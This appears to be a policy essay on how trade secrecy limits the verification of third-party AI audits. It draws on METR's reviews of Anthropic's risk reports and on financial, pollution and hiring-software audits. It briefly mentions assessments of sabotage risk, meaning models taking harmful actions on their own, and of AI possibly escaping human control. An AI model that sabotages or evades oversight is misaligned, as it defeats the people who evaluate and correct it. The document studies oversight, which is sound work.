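# Trade secrecy and verifiability in third-party audits of AI

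## What an AI audit claims and what trade secrecy protects

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside body examines a company's systems or practices and reports a conclusion about them. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, software that matches DNA samples, and the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models. Auditors of frontier models are usually called evaluators. Companies keep much of the evidence auditors need secret because rivals would profit from it, and the law protects such information as a trade secret. An auditor may therefore publish a conclusion but withhold the evidence for it.

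In a case from November 2026, evaluators could publish their conclusion but had to keep most of their reasons private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. According to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included metrics from two stages of training, the computing power used in each, and test scores of internal models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted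 a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help rival developers move faster.

### Claims, evidence and opinions

At least three parties have a stake in an audit. The company holds the system and the records, the auditor examines them, and regulators, customers, other scientists and the public rely on the result because they cannot look for themselves. Whether a claim is verifiable therefore depends on who is checking it. METR, for example, could compare Anthropic's statements with internal data, which a newspaper reader cannot do.

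An audit report mixes the company's claim, the evidence, and the auditor's opinion, which a reader should keep apart. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that the models take on their own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. In its opinion, METR agreed with Anthropic's claim.

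An opinion can concern whether a claim is true or only whether it is well supported. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evaluators objected in particular to a survey of how staff used the models, which they thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. These objections mean that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be low, but they do not imply that it was high.

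### The legal test for a trade secret

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), section 1839 of title 18, sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

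The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The two tests are nearly the same, and neither requires registration, so a company can assert a trade secret without the prior examination that a patent requires.

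US and EU trade-secret law restrict how people learn a secret and pass it on, but do not stop others from discovering the same information on their own. US law allows reverse engineering and independent derivation. EU law allows people to observe, study or test a publicly available product, according to an overview by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Someone who buys access to a chatbot does not break trade-secret law by probing it with questions, although a contract may forbid the probing.

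The US definition of misappropriation covers anyone who discloses a secret without consent after acquiring it under a duty to keep it, so an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the training records and then publishes them could face a trade-secret claim on top of a contract claim. The recitals to the EU directive treat acquiring a secret in a legally required audit as lawful, but leave any duty of confidentiality on the auditor in place. They also allow for whistleblowers who reveal misconduct in the public interest, and for laws that oblige companies to disclose secrets to authorities or the public.

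These definitions are broad. The US statute covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information. The EU recitals exclude little beyond trivial information and the ordinary skills of employees. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, lists what an AI company could plausibly claim: model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), algorithms, architecture, training data, the amount of computing power, research ideas, and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a certain capability could qualify.

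Companies withhold this wider range of material. Anthropic (2025) asked a court to seal parts of a hearing transcript that concerned its datasets. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic scored zero on a question about the main sources of user data in its training. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists internal test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey among the non-public evidence behind the February risk report.

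Withholding information does not make it a trade secret, though, and companies' claims of secrecy often go untested. Hattingh points out that whether something is a trade secret may be settled only in court, and that until then a company has every incentive to treat a doubtful secret as a real one. In a copyright suit that book authors brought over Anthropic's training data, both sides asked to keep large parts of the record from the public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) describes "an epidemic of oversealing". The district judge denied every motion to seal then pending, and the parties came back with narrower redactions. This is only one case, and it involved litigants rather than auditors, but the redactions first proposed were evidently wider than they needed to be.

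### Secrecy for business and secrecy for security

Companies also withhold information because it is dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information "could be useful to malicious actors" and some is commercially sensitive, like compute or training information. A competitor could benefit from knowing how much computing power a company uses, but that figure would be of little use to someone planning a poisoning. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards may have no market value and still help someone do harm. Model weights are both commercially sensitive and dangerous, since a thief could sell or misuse them.

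The two reasons call for different treatment. A regulator does not compete with AI companies, so it can read a compute figure with little commercial harm to the company if it keeps the figure confidential. Information that helps attackers is dangerous wherever it is stored, including on the auditor's own computers. In an August update, METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information and regards both incidents as near-misses. METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, to limit what a leak could reveal.

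Hattingh proposes writing the distinction into AI transparency statutes. His clause would bar a company from redacting a trade secret that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, but would still let it redact the same passage on grounds of public safety or national security. These grounds can be hard to separate from trade secrecy, as Anthropic's stated reason for the METR redactions shows. Information that speeds up other developers is commercially valuable, and anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast also has a safety reason to withhold it.

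### Where secrecy limits an audit

Secrecy can limit what an auditor may see, run, and publish, and it can prevent others from checking the auditor.

The company chooses which records an auditor may see, unless a law or a court takes that choice away. METR had wide access to Anthropic, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. An auditor can report that a record was missing but cannot know how it would have changed the findings.

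Permission to run tests is separate from permission to read documents. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and look at the outputs; white-box access also allows inspection of the weights and internal activity. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives an invented example that shows what each permission lets an auditor find. An insurance agency advertises "the fairest rates possible" from proprietary AI, and customers complain. The auditor finds, just by submitting test applications, that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. The auditor needs the agency's systems and development records to find the cause, which is old data from a time when many young drivers lived there.

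What an auditor can publish depends on the contract. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right matters because, without it, readers might not be able to tell a report whose main evidence was redacted from one that never had more evidence.

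Someone else has to be able to check the auditor's work. A second evaluator, a regulator or a court could repeat it if they had the same records. If nobody else may see those records, readers can judge the audit only by the auditor's reputation, which makes it hard to tell a careless audit from a careful one.

### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

The economic argument for secrecy is that a company pays for years of research, while a rival that reads the result pays nothing. The EU recitals put this in terms of "first-mover returns": if companies cannot protect what they have learned, they invest less in learning it. Publication is also irreversible, because no court can make competitors forget a training method. US courts even treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, as Hattingh recounts, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency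 would be unlawfully taking Monsanto's property if it published pesticide data that the company had submitted under a promise of secrecy. Disclosure was lawful for data that Monsanto submitted after the promise had lapsed.

Another argument for secrecy in AI is about speed. If the main danger is that companies are improving their models faster than anyone can make them safe, an audit report that explains how one company improves its models would add to the danger the audit was meant to measure.

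The most practical argument for accepting redactions is that companies can refuse access. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and might not have done so if METR had demanded full publication. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions, accepts them for this reason: "if this is what it takes to get the report then so be it." The argument is strong while access is voluntary, but much weaker once a legislature can compel it. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to ask for the full report.

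Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes the best case for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that evaluators have to make many judgement calls when they investigate whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring this. Outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view rather than trust that every call was right. Outside scientists also have different incentives from company staff, since they gain less from moving fast. Published evidence also lets everyone see which evaluators are competent, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

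METR's work at Anthropic partly supports this. The evaluators wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. More readers would help most with evidence of that kind. But an evaluator with private access found fault with the February survey, so errors can come to light without full publication, provided the auditor is free to report them.

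Cotra does not ask for full disclosure. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included a methodology appendix but left out the prompts and code, and she still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The obvious compromise is to publish the safety evidence and keep the training methods secret, but the two cannot always be separated. Hattingh imagines a company that redacts the whole procedure for a new, efficient safety test because any competitor could rebuild the test from its basic premise. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

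### Five kinds of audit claim

How much damage secrecy does depends on what the auditor is claiming, and audit claims come in five kinds.

A *test result* is a statement of what happened when someone ran a particular test on a particular version of a system. In the insurance example, the statement is that the system gave these quotes for these test applications from these addresses. Anyone with the same system and inputs can repeat the test.

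A *property of a system* is a statement about how the system behaves in general, including on untested inputs. An example is that the pricing software charges people in some districts more than people in others. The auditor infers the property from test results, so the reliability of the inference depends on the choice of tests. Knowing the cause of the behavior, such as the outdated accident data, makes the inference much more reliable.

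A *company practice* is something that people at the company do. For example, Cotra says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. An auditor could not confirm this by questioning a finished model and would need logs, schedules and interviews, most of which the company can call confidential.

A *completeness claim* is a claim that nothing relevant was left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with the completeness claim that, except where the report notes it, no company's redactions removed anything important to METR's conclusions. One counterexample would refute this, but a reader could confirm it only by seeing everything the companies redacted. The auditor has a similar difficulty, because a company can fail to tell it that a record exists.

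An *overall judgement of risk* combines the other kinds of claims with an estimate of what could go wrong. One example is the judgement that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It rests on test results, company practices, and the assumption that METR saw what mattered, and people with the same records can weigh them differently. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but also called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

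## Financial audits: confidential evidence, public opinions and known failures

Readers of METR's reviews have to take much of the evidence on trust, as investors have long done with company accounts. A public company publishes its accounts with a short opinion from an outside accounting firm, which keeps the contracts, invoices and bank letters behind that opinion confidential. This system works well enough that people rely on it when buying shares, but it failed badly at Enron in 2001 and at Wirecard in 2020.

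### How an audit works without publishing its evidence

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and in doing so they make claims that auditors call assertions, such as that the cash on the balance sheet exists, that the company owns it, and that the accounts include all its debts. The auditor collects evidence for each assertion.

No auditor checks every transaction. *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), a study of the Wirecard audits that the German accounting firm Rödl & Partner wrote for the country's parliament, describes how auditors usually work. They judge where errors or fraud are most likely, test those areas hardest, and aim for reasonable rather than complete certainty. Within an area they usually test a sample. For example, an auditor might trace each of 200 invoices, out of 50,000, to a delivery and a payment. An error matters to the opinion only if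 it is material, meaning large enough to change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts.

A letter from a bank is better evidence than a memo from the company's managers, because the bank keeps its own records and has less reason to lie. Auditors therefore write to banks and customers to confirm balances. This works only if the auditor controls where the letter goes and who answers it. Before the Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003, it got its auditors to send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers, according to Fortune (2020).

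The auditor records all this in working papers, which stay confidential. Investigators who later read them assume that nobody made a check unless the papers mention it, a rule known as "not documented, not done". The public gets only the opinion, which comes in a few standard forms. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture, and a qualified one means that they do so except in some stated respect. An adverse opinion means that the accounts do not give a fair picture. An auditor who could not get enough evidence issues a disclaimer, refusing to give an opinion.

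Investors who lose money can sue the auditor, and regulators can fine it or bar it from auditing. Both can obtain the auditor's working papers, which the public cannot see. In the United States, a public body also routinely inspects a selection of them.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships that were independent only on paper. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, which erased more than $500 million of profit, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year.

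Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and about $27 million for other work. Refusing to sign the audit opinion would have put both sources of income at risk. The other work included advice on the partnerships. A committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of them, so the firm was auditing arrangements it had helped to design. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert, from Enron matters. He had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Enron had complained about him.

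The auditors had also let known errors pass. In 1997, when Enron's profit was $105 million, Andersen proposed corrections of $51 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen accepted this on the ground that the amount was immaterial.

In October 2001 Andersen's Houston staff learned that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was asking questions about Enron. Citing the firm's document retention policy, they shredded paper and deleted emails for more than two weeks, stopping on November 9, after the SEC had demanded the records. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had told the jury too little about criminal intent, but the firm had already collapsed.

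Andersen's dependence on its client was the main cause of this failure. Andersen knew about the 1997 errors and had heard its own expert's objections, although Enron did hide some things from it, including a side agreement that meant one partnership, Chewco, should have been in Enron's accounts. Confidentiality made the failure harder to notice, because investors saw neither the errors nor the objections. It also made the shredding more serious. Confidential evidence is not widely copied as public evidence is, so the working papers may be the only way to check the auditor.

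### How EY accepted Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments for online shops. It served some of them through partner companies in Dubai, the Philippines and Singapore, which supposedly processed the payments and owed Wirecard a commission. Rödl & Partner found that this arrangement was partly meant to move gambling, adult entertainment and other risky business away from Wirecard's own bank. On paper, the partners brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. Wirecard's auditor was EY (Ernst & Young), one of the "Big Four" accounting firms along with Deloitte, KPMG and PwC.

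Little of the commission reached a bank account in Wirecard's name. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes how the partners supposedly paid most of it into escrow accounts managed by a trustee, as security in case they lost money on shops that Wirecard had sent them. Every quarter the trustee sent Wirecard a letter with the balance, which Wirecard entered in its books as a single sum without recording individual payments.

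EY then had to decide whether this money counted as cash. Its staff first wrote in the 2015 working papers that it did not, because Wirecard could not spend it freely. They later decided that it did, on the grounds that Wirecard could swap the deposits for a bank guarantee within three months. Rödl & Partner found nothing in the papers showing that any bank had offered such a guarantee. Counting the money as cash made Wirecard's balance sheet look much stronger.

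To check that the money existed, EY obtained confirmations from the trustee. These matched Wirecard's books exactly because Wirecard had taken the figures in its books from the same trustee. EY needed a letter from the bank. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that between 2016 and 2018 the auditors relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee for money supposedly held at OCBC Bank in Singapore.

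In late 2019 the trustee resigned. A law firm in Asia took over, and Wirecard said the money had moved to two other banks. While auditing the 2019 accounts, EY concluded that the balance confirmations it had received were false. PYMNTS's *EY Says Wirecard Gave False Statements During 2019 Audit* reports that the Philippines, where the two banks were, investigated and found that the money had never arrived. According to the European markets regulator ESMA, Wirecard announced on June 22, 2020, that €1.9 billion was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later.

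EY's files contained several warnings. In March 2015 its fraud specialists tried to establish whether PayEasy, a Philippine partner that owed Wirecard €62.5 million, was a real business. PayEasy's website did not work, it had left the address that Wirecard supplied, and a government registry could not confirm whether it was still active. About two hours after EY's Manila office reported the registry's response, PayEasy emailed reassuring explanations to Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. Marsalek forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, who forwarded it to EY. As far as the papers show, nobody at EY checked it, and the memo on the inquiry ended with "no objections". The auditors had also traced a payment of €23 million on PayEasy's account to a sender they described as an unknown third party, but had not investigated further.

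Two years later, after a whistleblower had accused senior managers of fraud, EY warned Wirecard on March 29, 2017, that it would qualify its opinion unless it got answers to more than 20 open questions. The answers came mostly as oral and written statements from the management board, some of whose members were possibly under suspicion themselves. EY issued an unqualified opinion on the group accounts one week after the warning.

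EY has said that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud and that its staff worked professionally and in good faith. German auditing rules partly support this defence because they allow auditors to treat documents as genuine unless there are signs that they are not. But there were such signs by 2015, and in that case the rules call for more checking.

Poor checking was therefore the main cause. EY's dependence on the client may also have contributed. That would fit with EY withdrawing its threat after a week, but the working papers do not show why it did so.

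Secrecy also mattered, and this part of the case supports more disclosure. Financial Times reporters had a leaked spreadsheet listing 34 customers whose payments had supposedly passed through one partner. They found that eight of the companies had already shut down, and 15 others said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of customers. Even so, the reporters had used one leaked document to raise doubts that the auditor, EY, had not resolved in years despite its legal access to the company. They did this by asking outsiders, which EY could have done without publishing anything.

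### What KPMG could not verify

The Financial Times articles led Wirecard's supervisory board to hire KPMG in October 2019 for a special investigation. KPMG was looking for fraud, so it wanted to trace transactions back to their origin, whereas an ordinary audit can stop sooner. In April 2020 it reported that it could not establish whether the partner revenues of 2016 to 2018 existed.

KPMG asked for the card transactions behind the revenue, the partners' contracts with the shops, and statements from the bank that held the escrow accounts. It received none of these for the three years, so the only evidence for about €1 billion of payments into escrow came from the trustee. KPMG could trace only €85 million of partner payments, which had gone to accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For the two new banks, it saw scans of confirmation letters addressed to EY, and a branch employee at one of the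 banks said that the money belonged to Wirecard. When KPMG reported, it had not received the direct replies it wanted from the banks' central offices, and it attributed the delay to the coronavirus.

Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million records of transactions from December 2019. In KPMG's interim analysis, the records' totals matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%, and nothing had yet raised significant doubts about the data's authenticity. Wirecard's administrator later concluded that the partner business had probably never existed. Even a close match across a large dataset is weak evidence if the suspected party could have produced both sets of figures.

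Wirecard read the report differently. Its *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) maintained that the revenues had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts", citing contracts, invoices and balance confirmations. The claim was in a sense true, because much of this was the kind of evidence that EY had accepted, and it shows that an unqualified opinion could give little assurance.

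KPMG moved names and business secrets into annexes and referred to the partners by number. Readers could still learn which records KPMG had requested but not received. An auditor can usually report that records are missing without revealing a trade secret.

### Inspecting the auditors

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it requires independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. The partner in charge has to change every five years. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. But the audited company still pays the auditor, and the act doesn't make companies change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen spoke in favour of requiring it.

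The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC and funded by a compulsory fee on companies and brokers. It sets auditing standards, disciplines firms and inspects their work. It inspects firms every year if they audit at least 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, read the working papers and question the staff. The board then publishes a report on the firm, without naming the companies whose audits it inspected.

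The figure that most people quote from these reports is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. Thomson Reuters gives the combined rates for the Big Four up to 2024, and a later Thomson Reuters article adds 2025:

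| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with a deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Other firms do much worse. In 2025 the rates were 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms that the board inspects every year. Across all inspected firms the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Among audits of brokerage firms it was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so these figures overstate how common the problem is among audits in general. They are still high for a profession with detailed standards and decades of practice.

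By law, the PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality control, such as how it trains and supervises staff, stay out of the public report for twelve months. After that, the board publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction. It released withheld parts of one earlier report under this rule in March 2026 and of two more in September. The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but companies and investors may rely on a firm for a year or more without knowing that the board's inspectors have found fault with it.

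The inspection process is also confidential, which makes the 2025 results hard to interpret. George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts them in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in the 2023 inspections to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Kramer puts the odds that the latest drop was due to chance at 1 in 6,000. He also calculates that the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14% to 17%, rather than 8%, if their earlier trend had continued. These calculations make luck an unlikely explanation, but they can't show whether audits improved, inspections became gentler or inspectors picked different audits.

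Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Firms see a draft report, have 30 days to contest it with the board, and can then ask the SEC for a review. The four reports' dates span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's four all had the same date. Kramer admits to speculating, and the law would stop the board from refuting the claim even if it were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) gives the industry's more favourable view, that the firms are making real progress on problems found in earlier inspections. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, but directors of the Big Four's clients could by asking the firms for their draft reports, and Congress could probably demand them.

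In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate took that part out. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The Canadian Accountant reports that the board's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Its disciplinary cases dropped from 51 to 37 in 2025, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board was still inspecting firms and publishing reports in September 2026.

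Inspection can therefore substitute for publication only while people have reason to trust the inspector. Relying on an inspector is better than trusting each auditor separately, because one inspector can compare many firms and demand their papers. But a government that wants weaker audits needs to weaken only the inspector, and much of the evidence that this had happened would be confidential.

### An experiment with polluting factories

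Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when that changes. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator.

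Under the existing system, auditors had to renew their licences every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. Despite these safeguards, the reports had little credibility. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements alone would have cost, so some auditors were evidently inventing the numbers.

The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm. The researchers chose half of the factories in each region at random and changed four things for them:

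- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings agreed with the back-checks.

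The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the agencies also took unannounced readings at a random sample of them, so the researchers could compare true and reported pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. It fell most at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest report reached the regulator.

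This is the best evidence available here that incentives can make audits more honest without full public disclosure. The auditors reported to the factory and the regulator throughout, and the experiment did not depend on publishing their readings. The researchers cannot tell which of the four changes mattered most because they introduced them together, although they have some weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. The regulator also already had the power to close a factory, and accurate reports might have changed little without it.

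### What carries over to AI

In finance, audit evidence can stay confidential and still be checked later. When Rödl & Partner's team examined the Wirecard audits for parliament, EY gave them its files on sealed laptops in its Berlin office. They had to leave their phones at reception and could not take screenshots, but they still reconstructed what EY had done and when. An AI evaluator's notes could be reviewed in the same way if the evaluator keeps them and somebody has the legal power to demand them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses finance as one of its models in proposing graded levels of assurance for AI audits and an "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB.

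Back-checks would work well for AI test results. A second evaluator, chosen at random and paid from a common fund, could rerun a sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same version of a model. Random assignment would also prevent a company from choosing a lenient evaluator. Company practices are harder to back-check because nobody can rerun them.

Finance also has settled standards. Thousands of accountants would broadly agree on what it takes to confirm a bank balance, so Rödl & Partner could measure EY's work against written rules. AI evaluators have no comparable rules and have not even agreed on who may do the work. Avani Desai, whose company sells such assessments, complains in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026) that a September agreement with AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining independence. Standards for AI would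 also have to allow for quick changes. A company's accounts describe a year that is over, while Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

The most important difference between financial and AI audits is who holds the records. A financial auditor can check a company's records with its bank. EY failed because it did not do this properly, though it could have. Only the company records most of what an AI evaluator needs to know, such as how it trained a model or what its staff use the model for. However, a cloud provider could confirm how much computing power a developer rented, and customers keep copies of a model's answers. For the rest, an AI evaluator can check that the company's records agree with one another but not that they are true, as was the case for KPMG with the December 2019 data.

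Liability is the least certain of the three. An investor who relied on false accounts can point to a specific loss and a signed audit opinion. Someone harmed by an AI system might struggle to show that a careless evaluation caused the harm, and a small nonprofit evaluator could not pay for a catastrophe. Evaluators who feared ruinous lawsuits might also refuse the work, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for those who act in good faith and follow established practice. The threat of lawsuits did not prevent the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard, but lawsuits did give people outside the firms a way to find out what had gone wrong.

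## Hiring software and DNA-matching software: voluntary audits and court-ordered review

Courts have also let outsiders examine secret software while it was still in use. In criminal cases, judges have ordered the makers of DNA-matching programs to show their source code to the defendant's experts. Makers of hiring software have mostly invited and paid their own auditors, and have had some say in the questions those auditors asked.

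### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and short games. In April and May 2020 the consultancy ORCAA, led by the author Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of it, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. These scored them on qualities such as adaptability and problem solving. The top scorers went on to an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

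ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the audit process "an extended conversation". ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and asked people how the software could fail, including HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then agreed on a list of fixes. The eight-page report does not mention ORCAA running the models or testing them on its own data.

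The main legal standard was the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to spot hiring practices that may discriminate. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of "adverse impact". ORCAA reported that HireVue made sure every assessment met this standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. Its report gave no selection rates, so readers cannot tell whether the assessments passed comfortably or narrowly.

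ORCAA disclosed that it had not looked at the assessments HireVue builds for individual clients and that it took HireVue's word on which fixes were finished. ORCAA had also encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, which ORCAA described as "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. In its press release of January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) called the same case "representative" and quoted ORCAA's most favourable finding, that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

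HireVue also controlled the release of the audit report. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), published on ORCAA's own website, sent readers to HireVue to download it. The same day, HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Fortune, 2021) suggested that damage control might have been one motive for the audit. According to ORCAA, HireVue had started phasing out facial analysis before the audit began.

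The audit did reveal one problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. A major cause was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the software score short answers, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a person. The report does not give the effect on those candidates' chances of an interview.

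### Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics

Researchers at Northeastern University examined the software of pymetrics, a start-up that screened applicants with online games, in much more depth. For each client, pymetrics had some of the client's current employees play the games, then trained a model to pick out applicants who played similarly. The company promised to use only models that had passed the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes how the researchers tested that promise in the summer of 2020.

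The two sides signed a contract first. Pymetrics paid the university in full, through a research grant, before the researchers delivered their findings. The researchers could publish any result, but not the company's code, data or internal manuals. If they found a problem, pymetrics had 30 days to fix it before the researchers discussed it in public. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, promised not to work for a competitor. Wilson links to the contract, the budget and the non-compete agreement in *Algorithm Audits*, so readers can judge the terms.

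In the contract, the researchers also agreed not to challenge the use of the four-fifths rule or pymetrics's choice of demographic groups, and not to test combined groups such as Black women.

Pymetrics gave the researchers the blank program that its data scientists filled in for each client, six completed examples, and one more completed project with all its data. It had picked five of the six examples at random from the previous six months' work. The researchers could run the code only on a virtual machine that pymetrics supplied. They didn't tell the company in advance what they would test.

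They first read the code and confirmed that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly to seven groups and did not use race or gender to train models. Then they acted as a dishonest client might, entering invented data, such as a workforce made up mostly of white men, to see if they could get the software to approve a biased model. Each time, the software either failed to produce a model or produced one that passed.

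The researchers also found that the code let a pymetrics data scientist upload a model without running the bias test. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers considered reasonable protection. Black players had more gaps in their game results than other groups, and pymetrics filled gaps with the median value for all players. Of the seven methods the researchers compared, this one was the worst at reproducing real results. The flaw made little practical difference, because pymetrics's model still passed the four-fifths rule when the researchers filled the gaps in the test data by the other methods.

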